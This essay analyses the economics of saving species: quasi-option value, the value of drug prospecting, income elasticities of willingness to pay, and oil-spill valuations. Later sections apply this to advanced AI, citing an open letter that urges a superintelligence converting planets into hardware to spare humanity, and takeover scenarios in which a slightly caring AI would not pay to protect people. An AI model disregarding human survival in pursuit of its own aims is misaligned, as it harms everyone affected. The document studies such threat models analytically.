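Bishop and Richard Ready showed in 1991 that this argument's conclusion reverses if the disease is certain and the doubt is about whether the plant contains a cure. The worst outcome of keeping the plant is then to pay $10 million, find no cure and suffer the disease anyway, a loss of $110 million. The worst outcome of letting it die out is still a loss of $100 million, so by the same reasoning it should be allowed to die out. Most searches for medicines look more like this second game.

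The rule's other weakness is that its exception for high costs doesn't specify how high is too high. Bishop thought economics alone couldn't settle that, because the people who would bear the loss of a species include generations not yet born. A government that finds any noticeable cost unacceptable can follow the rule and protect almost nothing. But the exception also makes the rule usable, since hardly anyone would accept unlimited costs to save a snail. American law has allowed similar exceptions since 1978, although Congress overrode its own exemption committee to finish the Tellico Dam.

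### What one more species is worth to a drug company

The most popular example of an unknown future use is a medicine. *Biodiversity Prospecting* (Simpson, 1997) reports that nearly a quarter of American prescription drugs contained ingredients derived from plants, and doctors treat leukaemia with compounds from Madagascar's rosy periwinkle. In the early 1990s, bioprospecting, the search for such products in wild organisms, seemed to offer a way to pay for conservation. The drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute a million dollars up front and promised royalties in return for access to its collections. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, the Costa Rican institute's director speculated that the country would soon earn more from bioprospecting than from coffee, which brought in $300 million a year.

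Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, argued that this confused the value of all species with the value of one more. If a useful compound is common, as caffeine is in both coffee and tea, researchers will find it in some other species. If it is rare, the extra species probably doesn't contain it. For a single search, the value of an extra species is:

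v = (pR − c) × (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that a species yields the drug, R is the profit from the drug, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. The first part is the expected profit from testing the extra species. The second is the chance that all the others fail, since the extra species is needed only if they do.

One estimate gives each plant species a 12 in a million chance of yielding a successful product. A success earns a profit of $450 million and each test costs $3,600, so the expected profit from a test is $1,800. An extra species adds value only if all 250,000 others fail, which has a 5 per cent chance, so it is worth about $90 per search. With 10.5 searches a year for ever, discounted at 10 per cent, the extra species is worth about $9,400.

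The estimate of $9,400 for an extra species is the highest that any value of p, the chance that a given species supplies the drug, can produce. If p is half as large, a test costs more than it can be expected to earn. If p is ten times as large, some other species will almost certainly supply the drug, and the extra one is worth far less than a cent. Spread over the land needed to keep a species alive, $9,400 comes to at most $21 a hectare, the figure for western Ecuador.

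In *Valuing Research Leads* (1999; journal version 2000), Rausser and Small objected that nobody searches at random. Researchers screened the venom of only 70 snake species before finding an anti-clotting drug good enough to test in people. They can use ecology, records of past discoveries and the knowledge of traditional healers to decide where to look first, and a company should pay extra for a promising lead because it saves the cost of testing many poor ones. Using the number of unique plants per hectare as a measure of promise, Rausser and Small valued the best land at about $9,000 a hectare, enough to compete with farming in some places. They conceded that a species with no particular promise is still worth almost nothing.

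The two estimates for western Ecuador differ by a factor of more than 400. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, tested whether better searching explained the gap by running Rausser and Small's model with the sites in random order. The value fell only from $9,177 to $8,836. Even with the least promising sites first, it was $8,455. Nearly all the difference came from other assumptions:

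| Assumption in the higher estimate | Effect on value |
|---|---|
| About 40,000 competing species, not 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Each extra hectare adds as many new leads as the last | × 4 |
| 26 searches a year, not 10.5 | × 2.5 |
| Tests cost about $900 a species, not $3,600 | × 2.5 |
| An error in the discounting code | × 1.1 |

Together, these multiply the value by about 344. Costello and Ward then collected a range of published figures for each quantity and averaged the value over the combinations. The average for the richest hotspot was $1.23 a hectare, or $14 if researchers test the best leads first. The most favourable combination gave $300 a hectare.

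All these figures measure what a company would pay, and patients may gain far more from a drug than its maker does. If R were ten times as large, the extra species would be worth about $264,000 under the formula instead of $9,400, again using the most favourable p. But Costello and Ward describe odds of 1 in 10,000 as more typical. At those odds, another species would almost certainly supply the drug, so an extra one is worth less than a cent even with the larger R.

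Experience in Costa Rica fits the low estimates. Merck invested less than $5 million in the venture, and the institute did not announce its first commercial successes, an enzyme for processing cotton and a fluorescent marker, until 2005, with a different company. Researchers have since extended such valuations to the sea. *A review of marine genetic resource valuations* (Krusberg, Schildt and colleagues, 2024) found 67 valuations, mostly concerned with money from drugs, and described the practice as still contentious.

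Costello and Ward also calculated that if a mass extinction left only 62,500 plant species, the richest land would be worth about $700 a hectare for drug research. The search for medicines would therefore start to pay for conservation only after three-quarters of the known plants were extinct.

### When the reason runs out

A drug company that pays to protect a forest for its chemistry needn't value the forest's existence at all. This makes usefulness a sturdier reason than concern in one way, since it can move people who care nothing for wildlife. But it lasts only as long as there is something left to find out. In the habitat example, suppose early research changes the probability that the plant is valuable before the owner first decides:

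| Probability that the plant is worth $100m | Value of waiting, no more learning | Value of waiting, with learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Developing now still yields 60. If the probability that the plant is valuable is 0.1, the owner should clear the land even though more information is coming. If it is 0.9, they should keep the land as it is, mainly because the plant is probably valuable; the chance to learn more adds very little. Once they know whether the plant is valuable, the quasi-option value is zero. If a species proves useless, quasi-option value is no longer a reason to save it, but someone who values its existence has the same reason to save it as before.

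The reason also weakens if people can recreate what they have destroyed. Suppose the owner could develop now and, if the plant proved valuable, restore it next period at a cost of C, including the lost income from the development. Developing now would then be worth:

60 + 0.4 × (100 − C)

Waiting is worth 64, so it is better than developing now only if C, the cost of restoring the plant, is more than 90. If C is 50, developing now is worth 80. Freezing seeds might be enough to keep C low. Fisher and Hanemann thought a single specimen of the wild corn would offer breeders poorer prospects than a living population, and wild plants also keep evolving new defences against disease. These are reasons to keep a good sample, but seldom reasons to keep every plant.

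Chakrabarti (2025) makes the same argument to a future superintelligence, in an open letter adapted from one that James Miller and three co-authors wrote in 2023. Chakrabarti argues that a system about to turn whole planets into computing hardware should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it should preserve humanity in case it later discovers a reason to want humans around. This argument would apply even to a system with no concern for people, unlike arguments that rely on an AI caring slightly about them. Chakrabarti concedes that the system might be able to destroy humanity's ecosystem and resurrect it later, but replies that this would probably take a lot of resources and that the resurrected humans would trust it less. The obvious objection is that genomes, libraries and detailed scans might serve the system as well, or a few thousand living people if the records left something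 out. Records might miss something that later turned out to matter, so a system that is still learning has a reason to be careful. But that would not require it to keep eight billion people, or to let the ones it kept live as they wished.

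## Whether richer people pay more

If a species turns out to be useless, its survival depends on people who value its existence and on how much they can spare. A household with twice the income might offer twice as much to save the whooping crane, or only slightly more. The income elasticity of willingness to pay (WTP) is the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in income:

income elasticity of WTP = ln(WTP₂ / WTP₁) ÷ ln(income₂ / income₁)

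If the income elasticity of willingness to pay is 1, rich and poor people offer the same share of their incomes. If it is between 0 and 1, richer people offer more dollars but a smaller share.

### The same loaf of bread

Surveys rarely find an income elasticity of WTP above 1, which would mean that WTP rises by a larger percentage than income. Many people assume that protecting nature is a luxury, partly because members of environmental groups tend to be richer than average. Economists call a good a luxury if its income elasticity of demand is above 1, so that the amount people buy rises by a larger percentage than their income. Some critics, including Daniel McFadden, took the survey results as evidence that contingent valuation is unreliable.

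Flores and Carson replied in *The Relationship between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay* (1995, published in a journal in 1997) that the two elasticities are different. The income elasticity of demand measures how much more of a good people choose to buy at a given price as their income rises. A survey about cranes measures how much people would pay for a fixed number of cranes. A rich person may want proportionately more loaves of bread than a poor person, but that doesn't mean they would pay proportionately more for the same loaf.

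For a small change in a single public good, the two are linked by a simple formula:

income elasticity of WTP = income elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily the things money buys can make up for having less of the good. Suppose wild places are a luxury with an income elasticity of demand of 1.5, and the elasticity of substitution is 3. The income elasticity of WTP is then only 0.5. If substitutes were much worse, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the income elasticity of WTP would be 3.

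Real people also enjoy many public goods at once, such as clean air and parks. If someone earns $50,000 and gets benefits worth another $50,000 from public goods, a 10 per cent pay rise increases the total by only 5 per cent. Partly for this reason, Flores and Carson expected the income elasticity of WTP to usually be below 1, even for luxuries. They also showed that it can't be inferred from the income elasticity of demand, or vice versa, without knowing how the goods substitute for each other. That answers the critics, but it also means that surveys about a fixed number of cranes can't show how many cranes a rich person would choose to pay for.

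### Evidence from 396 surveys

The largest analysis of the question is by Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*. They looked for contingent valuation studies of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, and left out products such as food and timber. Of 1,165 studies that seemed relevant from their abstracts, 396 reported both the average WTP and the average income of the people surveyed, or enough to work them out. This gave 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. The researchers then fitted:

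ln WTP = a + ξ ln income + other features of the survey

The estimated income elasticity of willingness to pay (WTP), ξ, is 0.59, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72. At that estimate, people in a country with twice the average income of another would offer about 50 per cent more.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, because the result evidently depends a good deal on which estimates are included and what the equation holds constant. When the researchers removed nearly all the other features from the equation, the elasticity fell to 0.38. An earlier draft, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2024), used 861 pairs and estimated the elasticity at about 0.8.

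The elasticity also varied with the type of benefit. The intervals here follow from the published standard errors:

| Benefit | Income elasticity of WTP | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | 0.04 to 0.82 |
| Air quality | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.85 |
| Beauty | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.79 |
| Recreation and ecotourism | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Biodiversity | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
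| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 | 0.50 to 1.24 |

The order may reflect how easily people can buy substitutes, since they can buy a water filter but not a sacred forest. But most of the intervals overlap, and many surveys count towards several rows because they valued several benefits together.

Differences between regions and income groups were larger. The elasticity was 0.82 in Europe and 0.28 in Asia. It was 0.67 for the quarter of estimates with the lowest incomes and 1.91 for the quarter with the highest. An elasticity above 1 would mean that rich societies devote a growing share of income to nature as their incomes rise, but the 1.91 estimate is unreliable because its interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.0 and the richer half of the sample as a whole gave only 0.71.

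### Wild species

Ecosystem services include many things people use. Jacobsen and Hanley (2009), in *Are There Income Effects on Global Willingness to Pay for Biodiversity Conservation?*, focused more closely on existence value. They collected 145 estimates from 46 contingent valuation studies of species and habitats in which non-use value played a major part, and found an income elasticity of willingness to pay of 0.38.

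Jacobsen and Hanley's estimate of 0.38 is much lower than the newer analysis's 0.77 for biodiversity, but much of the difference may come from what each analysis adjusted for. Jacobsen and Hanley's equation included only income. When the newer analysis adjusted for almost nothing, it also gave 0.38, though for all ecosystem services.

Income explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in Jacobsen and Hanley's data. When they added every feature of the surveys to a related equation, income's effect was no longer statistically significant. They also checked whether richer respondents offered more than poorer ones within the same survey. The original researchers had reported a significant positive effect for 39 per cent of the estimates and no significant effect for 27 per cent, and they didn't report a result for the rest. Significant effects were more common when the payment was a donation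 than when it was compulsory, perhaps because people asked about a tax think more about what society should do than about their own budgets.

The analyses of endangered species are no more consistent, and disagree even on whether people in rich countries are willing to pay more than people in poor ones.

Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), in *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, may have found one reason for the inconsistency. They estimated an income elasticity of willingness to pay between 0.44 and 0.51 for species in general, but 1.135 for critically endangered species. If that is right, richer people offer a smaller share of their income than poorer people do for a species that is doing fairly well, and a slightly larger share for one close to extinction.

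### Substitutes and relative prices

Economists use these elasticities to estimate how the value of nature will change as the world gets richer. They often assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same however much nature is left. If C is the amount of ordinary goods a person consumes, E is the amount of nature and k is a constant, then:

WTP for one more unit of nature = k × (C / E)^(1/σ)

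The income elasticity of WTP is then 1/σ, so an elasticity of 0.59 implies that σ is about 1.7. Ordinary goods can make up for lost nature to some extent, but they do so less and less well as nature gets scarcer. The value of a unit of nature, relative to ordinary goods, grows at this rate:

relative price change = ξ × (growth of ordinary goods − growth of nature)

Drupp and colleagues estimated that income per person grew by 1.82 per cent a year between 1993 and 2016, while nature declined by 1.01 per cent a year. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59 gives a rise in nature's value of about 1.7 per cent a year. Rising incomes account for 1.1 points of this and the growing scarcity of nature for 0.6. For forests, which shrank more slowly, the rise was 1.27 per cent a year. The World Bank had assumed no change when it estimated the non-timber value of the world's forests, and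 including this growth over a century raised its estimate by 40 per cent.

The 1.01 per cent figure is rough because it is an unweighted average of trends in forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and climate, and nobody knows how much weight each should get.

The assumption of a constant σ is also doubtful. Conte and colleagues found that species become harder to replace as they become rarer, which this formula rules out. The formula also fits the bird study badly. When 8.3 million waterfowl are safe anyway, saving another 200,000 hardly changes E. The formula therefore implies that people should pay nearly 100 times as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000, but the Georgia shoppers offered only 10 per cent more.

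### A thousand times richer

Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when incomes are very far apart. If income rises a thousandfold at an elasticity of 0.6, the sum offered rises by:

1,000^0.6 ≈ 63 times

Since 63 is about 6 per cent of 1,000, the share of income falls to about 6 per cent of what it was. Take a household that earns $50,000 a year and would pay $36 to protect whooping cranes, and suppose its income rises to $50 million:

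| Income elasticity of WTP | Increase in the sum | New sum | Share of income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 times | $571 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 63 times | $2,271 | 6.3% |
| 0.77 | 204 times | $7,350 | 20% |
| 1 | 1,000 times | $36,000 | 100% |

Both 0.4 and 1 are within the range of published estimates for wildlife, but the payments they predict differ by a factor of 63. The confidence interval around 0.59 is itself wide enough to include increases from 22-fold to 145-fold. At the elasticity of 1.91 for the richest quarter, the household would pay $19 million a year for a single species, or 39 per cent of its income. An elasticity above 1 cannot hold at all incomes, because at a high enough income the household would be offering more than it had.

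Nobody has observed changes of this size, and no respondent was a million times richer than another. Each point in these analyses is the average for a group of survey respondents, and averaging would hide a few millionaires. None of the groups in Jacobsen and Hanley's data had an average income above $100,000.

The comparisons also involve people in different places. Norwegians and Kenyans, for example, differ in schooling, wildlife and trust in government as well as income, and any of these could affect how much they offer to pay. A better test would follow the same people as they grew richer. Researchers have repeated some surveys with the same respondents, but usually over only a few years, and they didn't design those surveys to study income.

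The surveys may also understate the effect of income. Felix Schläpfer has argued that respondents take hints from the amounts a questionnaire mentions. If rich and poor people see the same amounts, their answers may be closer together than their real values are. Drupp and colleagues accept that this would make their estimate too low but know of no clear test of it.

### Rich countries and rich donors

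If people are willing to pay more for nature as they get richer, we might expect rich countries to lose fewer species. Economists use the term "Environmental Kuznets Curve" for a pattern in which environmental damage first rises with national income and then falls. Jacobsen and Hanley cite a study of 113 countries by Michael McPherson and Michael Nieswiadomy, who found signs of this pattern in the numbers of threatened birds and mammals.

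That is weak evidence that wealth saves species. A country that has already lost its most vulnerable animals has fewer left that could become threatened, and rich countries import food and timber from places where producing them destroys habitat. The comparison also can't separate the effect of people's greater willingness to pay from the effects of better government or a shift from farming to services.

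Economic growth has not been enough to halt the global decline of wildlife. At the rates Drupp and colleagues report, income per person rose by about half between 1993 and 2016. Over the same period, the Red List Index, which tracks extinction risk, worsened by about 9 per cent. The Living Planet Index, which tracks the size of monitored animal populations, fell by nearly half, although a small share of species accounts for much of that fall. People may well have become willing to pay more for wildlife, but the same growth increased demand for land, fish and timber.

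Studying very rich donors would be a more direct test, but good data on what share of their money they give to wildlife are lacking. One very large gift came in 2018, when the businessman Hansjörg Wyss pledged $1 billion over ten years to protect land and oceans. With a survey-based elasticity of 0.6, someone with 10,000 times the household's income would offer only about $9,000 a year for the cranes. But Wyss was paying to protect many places and could choose how many, like a shopper buying more loaves in Flores and Carson's example. His pledge shows that a rich person's total spending on nature can far exceed what they would pay for any one rescue, but it is weak evidence about rich people in general, because billionaires who give nothing to wildlife don't announce it.

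## Adding up many small values, and comparing them with one agent's

Hansjörg Wyss could pay to protect a stretch of land by himself. A household that would give up $30 to keep a species alive can't save it alone, because almost any rescue costs far more. But a hundred million such households together value the species at $3 billion. So when people each care only a little, how much they can save depends on how many of them there are. A single person with all those households' wealth might offer much less than $3 billion.

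### Why the values add

Suppose a refuge that would keep some cranes alive costs $50 a year, and three neighbours, Ruth, Daniel and Maya, would each pay up to $20 a year for it. None of them would buy it alone. But all three benefit in full if the cranes survive, whereas a slice of cake feeds only one person, so the refuge is worth $60 a year to them together. If they split the cost, each pays about $16.67 and is better off.

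A species is worth saving, on this reasoning, if the sum of what everyone would pay exceeds the cost:

WTP₁ + WTP₂ + … + WTPₙ > C

For something whose amount can vary, such as hectares of habitat, the best amount is the one at which people's combined willingness to pay (WTP) for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Economists call this Samuelson's condition, after his 1954 paper, although he traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

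Loomis (2000), in *Vertically Summing Public Good Demand Curves*, uses a version of this comparison that allows for the harm taxes do by discouraging work and trade. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy $1.25, a $50 refuge paid for by taxes would have to be worth $62.50, so the neighbours' $60 is no longer enough.

Applying the condition to a whole country requires finding out what millions of people would pay. Carson notes that as early as 1943 Howard Bowen suggested polling a representative sample, which Bowen thought might be more accurate than a general vote in which many people stay at home.

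### Two oil spills

Surveys after two American oil spills show how small sums add up to very large totals. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) fully describes the State of Alaska's survey on the Exxon Valdez spill. Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors, including Carson, published the Deepwater Horizon results in 2017, seven years after that spill released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

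| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 1,043 | 3,656 |
| Proposed programme | Two ships to escort each tanker through Prince William Sound | A relief well drilled alongside each new well |
| Payment | One-off federal tax | One-off tax |
| Sum per household | $30 (median) | $153 (cautious mean) |
| Households | 90.8 million | 112.6 million |
| Total | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |

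As in the Alaska survey, the Gulf interviewers told people to expect another spill unless the programme went ahead. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) explains that crews took three months to stop the Deepwater Horizon leak because they had to start a relief well from scratch. With a relief well already in place, crews could stop a leak in days.

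Neither total measures the value of keeping a species in existence. Interviewers in the Alaska survey said that the spill had killed 75,000 to 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction, and that the bird populations would recover within three to five years. Respondents to the Gulf survey were also told about lost recreation trips, so the Gulf total includes some use value.

The two totals aren't directly comparable either, because one uses the median and the other uses the mean, which Samuelson's condition requires. The Exxon Valdez total rises to $4.87 billion with a conservative mean of $53.60, and to $7.19 billion with a mean of $79.20 from a smooth curve fitted to the same answers. Carson also cites an estimate of $4 million for the recreation people lost in Prince William Sound. A cancelled trip probably cost a visitor more than $30, but there were few visitors compared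 with the tens of millions of households.

Bishop and his co-authors described a shorter list of injuries to some respondents and a longer one to others. The longer list added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. It raised mean willingness to pay per household from $136 to $153, and the total from $15.3 billion to $17.2 billion. The extra animals increased the total by an eighth, whereas doubling the number of households would have doubled it. When individual answers respond weakly to scope, the total depends much more on the number of people asked to pay than on the number of animals harmed.

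Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) notes how small that difference is, and raises the possibility that the survey's designers skewed the survey towards the sum the legal process was likely to produce. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, but only $8.8 billion of that was for damage to natural resources, so the match is not very close. The interviews also ended in 2014, and the government had the results before it settled, so the survey is more likely to have influenced the settlement than the other way round.

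### Whose values count

To save money, Alaska's researchers interviewed only English speakers, and they left the other 2.7 per cent of American households out of the total. They also left out everyone abroad, which is reasonable in a lawsuit on behalf of the American public, but the resulting total doesn't measure how much people in general cared about the Sound. Economists call the question of whose values to count "standing". In 1986 Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae described it as crucial and rarely addressed.

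Loomis combined four surveys that covered salmon, two kinds of spotted owl, a group of 62 threatened species and two programmes for California's wetlands and waterbirds. In all seven of his equations, people who lived further away would pay less, and the effect was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in six. On average, residents of the state where the animals lived received only 13 per cent of the national benefit.

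If the 13 per cent figure is right, a programme worth $100 million to the country and costing $20 million would be worth about $13 million to its home state. A state government that counted only its own residents would turn it down. This is an argument against leaving endangered species to the states, but not a conclusive one, because the figure is uncertain. For the Mexican spotted owl, willingness to pay falls by about $3.40 for every hundred miles in one of Loomis's equations, and by about $12 each time the distance doubles in another. Between 1,000 and 2,000 miles away, that is a drop of $34 in the first and $12 in the second. The margin of error for equations of the second kind was so wide that, for some species, the home state might receive the entire benefit.

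People who live nearby may hope to see the animals, so some of the decline with distance probably reflects use value. Loomis expected pure existence value, such as the value of an obscure plant, to fall very slowly with distance or not at all. He found that the amount people would pay for the salmon did not drop suddenly at the Washington state border, which suggests that state loyalty was not the main cause of the decline.

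Deciding whom to count can change a total more than any refinement of the survey question. Whitehead and his co-authors first put the loss to recreational fishing from the Deepwater Horizon spill at $585 million. Kenneth Train, whom BP was funding, objected, and they then published a correction with a best estimate of $78 million. The worst mistake Whitehead admits to is using an oversimplified rule to add up the losses.

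Adding up also magnifies any error in the average answer. If the average in the Gulf survey was $10 too high, the total was $1.1 billion too high. Binder (2020), in *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, recounts complaints that existence value is ambiguous and has little connection to observable behaviour.

### The minority who care most

The typical household contributes little to these totals. In the Exxon Valdez survey, the 29 per cent of people who would pay less than $5 count as zero in the cautious mean, while the 22 per cent who would pay more than $120 supply 71 per cent of it. The Gulf survey's mean depends even more on the people who would pay most. Among those who saw the longer list of injuries, 42 per cent of people asked for $15 refused, and 28 per cent of people asked for $435, the highest tax, accepted. People who would pay that much supply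 about 80 per cent of the mean.

These people care a lot only compared with their neighbours. Just 17 of the 1,043 people in the Exxon Valdez survey agreed to pay more than 1 per cent of their income.

A vote gives this minority less influence than Samuelson's condition does, because every vote counts equally, however strongly the voter cares. Only 38 per cent of respondents in the Gulf survey supported the programme at a tax of $135, although it was worth at least $153 to the average household. A referendum on an equal tax of $135 would therefore have rejected a programme worth more than it cost. In principle, charging keen households more and indifferent ones less would solve the problem, but a government can't easily tell which households are keen, and those households would have a reason to hide it.

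Some of the minority who supported the tax may not really be willing to pay it. Support in the Gulf survey fell only from 35 to 28 per cent when the tax rose from $265 to $435. That could be because supporters care deeply, or because some people say yes to any price. If half of the 28 per cent would actually pay nothing, the mean falls to about $92 and the total to about $10 billion.

### A hundred million households and one agent

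Suppose that one agent, perhaps an advanced AI, owned everything that a hundred million households own and cared about a species exactly as a typical household does. Samuelson's condition still applies, but the sum has only one term. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, makes the same point about a loaf of bread. Nobody else values your bread, so the sum is just what you would pay for it.

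If N is the number of households, w is what each would pay and ξ is the income elasticity of WTP, then:

Many households: N × w = 100,000,000 × $30 = $3 billion

One agent: N^ξ × w = 100,000,000^0.6 × $30 ≈ $1.9 million

The elasticity of 0.6 is close to the best estimate from surveys. At that elasticity, the single agent offers about 1/1,600 of what the households offer combined, even though the wealth and the preference are the same. The two offers are equal only if N^ξ = N, which for any N above 1 means an elasticity of exactly 1. At 0.9 the agent would offer $475 million, less than a sixth of the households' total. Above 1 it would offer more than they do.

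The gap opens gradually as the same wealth passes into fewer hands:

| Number of owners | Each one's wealth, in households | Each one's offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | $30 | $3 billion |
| 1 million | 100 | $475 | $475 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 | 100 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |

These figures are illustrations and not forecasts, since no survey has included anyone remotely as rich as the owners in the lower rows.

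The gap matters only for rescues that cost between $1.9 million and $3 billion. If the $30 is a yearly sum, many rescues fall below that range. Estimates by Donal McCarthy and co-authors imply that moving a threatened bird species down one category of extinction risk costs about $1 million a year on average, so the single agent would pay to do this for a typical species if asked about that species alone. Protecting the northern spotted owl may have cost $1.3 billion a year in lost timber, which the households would accept but the single agent would not.

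### Drawing one preference instead of millions

A large population almost certainly includes some people who care intensely, but a single agent has only one set of preferences and may not care intensely. To illustrate the effect of this difference, we can assume that the elasticity is 1, so that wealth doesn't affect the comparison, and that the agent's preference is drawn at random from those of the people in the Exxon Valdez survey.

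If the escort ships cost the equivalent of $50 per household, the population should buy them, because mean willingness to pay is at least $53.60. The chance that the single agent would buy them is between 38 and 54 per cent. If the ships cost $120 per household, the population should refuse, but there is a 22 per cent chance that the agent would still pay. Relying on a single draw instead of the mean therefore makes protection less likely when it is fairly cheap and more likely when it is expensive. But if we already know that the agent's concern is slight, it cannot be one of the 22 per cent who would pay $120.

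The single agent has an advantage over the households because it can't free ride. It gets the whole benefit of anything it pays for and has no one else to rely on to pay, so it needs no taxes, treaties or fundraising. The households might value a species at $3 billion and still raise very little. Even so, free riding and weak institutions would have to eliminate more than 99.9 per cent of that value before the households spent less than an agent that spends $1.9 million. For the northern spotted owl, the shortfall is about that large when measured by agencies' spending alone, but far smaller if the lost timber is also counted.

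Besides raising the mean, people who care intensely can sue, as the opponents of the Tellico Dam did, buy land, or persuade others. They also send the government comments like those Ando studied. If most people lose interest in cranes, the remaining enthusiasts can keep the cranes alive until others change their minds, whereas nobody with any resources is left to object if a single agent loses interest.

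A population also has organised opponents of preservation, such as loggers, dam builders and people who fear wolves, and they can persuade others just as well. A single agent has no timber lobby, but it may want the forest for some purpose of its own, and then no part of it has the job of arguing for the owl. When a loss is irreversible, internal disagreement probably helps preservation on balance, because advocates can protect a species by delaying its destruction. Their opponents have to win only once, however, which limits how much the advocates can achieve.

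An AI system running as a hundred million copies would resemble the households in one way and a single agent in another. If each copy controlled its own budget and would spend $30 of it on the species, the copies would offer $3 billion, as the households do. But if all the copies had the same values, those values would still be a single sample, with no minority that cared more than the rest.

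## How a weak preference scales with its owner's resources

The single agent's offer of $1.9 million depends on an income elasticity of 0.6, which economists measured among people. An agent with different aims might offer the full $3 billion, or only $30. The amount depends on how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable to the agent, both on the species and on everything else, so knowing that it cares a little about the species isn't enough to predict the offer.

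### Two aims and one budget

Suppose an agent has resources R and spends c of them on others. It gives weight e to others and 1 − e to its other aims. The calculations here are illustrative and don't come from a published study. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares similar kinds of preference.

If both aims have logarithmic value, every doubling of spending is worth as much as the last one:

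U = (1 − e) ln(R − c) + e ln c

The agent does best when one more dollar would add the same value to either aim:

(1 − e) / (R − c) = e / c, so c = eR

It spends the share e of whatever it has. If e is 0.001, that is a tenth of one per cent.

Now suppose the other aims are linear, so that the agent wants its millionth factory as much as its first. Its concern for others is still logarithmic:

U = (1 − e)(R − c) + e ln c

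1 − e = e / c, so c = e / (1 − e)

R no longer appears, so this agent spends the same amount however rich it becomes. The amount depends on the unit of measurement, because a weight on a linear aim has no meaning without one. With a unit of $1 billion, the agent spends about $1 million, the same as the first agent spends when it has $1 billion.

If both aims are linear, the agent puts all its resources into the one with more weight and none into the weaker one. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and has no wish for variety. That person spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples.

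The reverse of the second case is an agent whose concern is linear while its other aims are logarithmic. It keeps (1 − e)/e units for itself, or $999 billion, and gives others all the rest. With e = 0.001 throughout, the agents spend these amounts on others:

| Other aims | Concern for others | With $1 billion | With $1 trillion | With $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | $1 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
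| Linear | Logarithmic | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0 | $1 billion | $999 trillion |

Greenblatt replied to the commenter that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. That describes the agent in the top row. He and the commenter disagreed more about how the preference scales with resources than about how strong it is.

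### All or nothing

Persistence value is an all-or-nothing concern. Suppose the species' survival is worth V once the agent has paid a fixed cost F, and nothing before that. A logarithmic agent pays if:

(1 − e) ln(R − F) + eV > (1 − e) ln R

which is the same as F / R < 1 − exp(−eV / (1 − e)).

With e = 0.001 and V = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.001, so the agent will pay for a $2 million rescue once it has about $2 billion, and will still pay if it gets richer. A linear agent pays only if F is less than eV/(1 − e), or about $1 million. That condition doesn't depend on R, so a linear agent never pays for the $2 million rescue, however rich it is.

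Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a planner who behaves like the logarithmic agent. She cares mostly about giving people the meat they want and very slightly about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap, but she starts to discourage it once the country reaches a certain level of wealth. If the country gets rich enough, it may not matter how much she cares about animals, provided she cares at all. They conclude that in a very rich future, avoiding a complete lack of altruism is more important than having a lot of it. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

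Their conclusion requires the planner's interest in cheap meat to fade as people get richer. If she valued each extra dollar of consumption as much as the last, the reform might never come. The reform could also come very late. In another of their examples, the world gives all 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year, at a total cost of $304 trillion, once this takes 5 per cent of world output. That requires an economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. A logarithmic planner with e = 0.001 and V = 1 would wait until it took 0.1 per cent, when the economy would be about 3,750 times its 2017 size, after nearly twelve doublings.

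### When the cost grows too

So far F has stayed the same while the agent got richer. But the cost of keeping a forest for owls was mostly timber that companies could not cut, and that kind of cost rises whenever someone finds a more profitable use for the land. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of chimpanzees. They are endangered even though many people try to protect them, because people also want their land and the wood on it, despite already having plenty of land.

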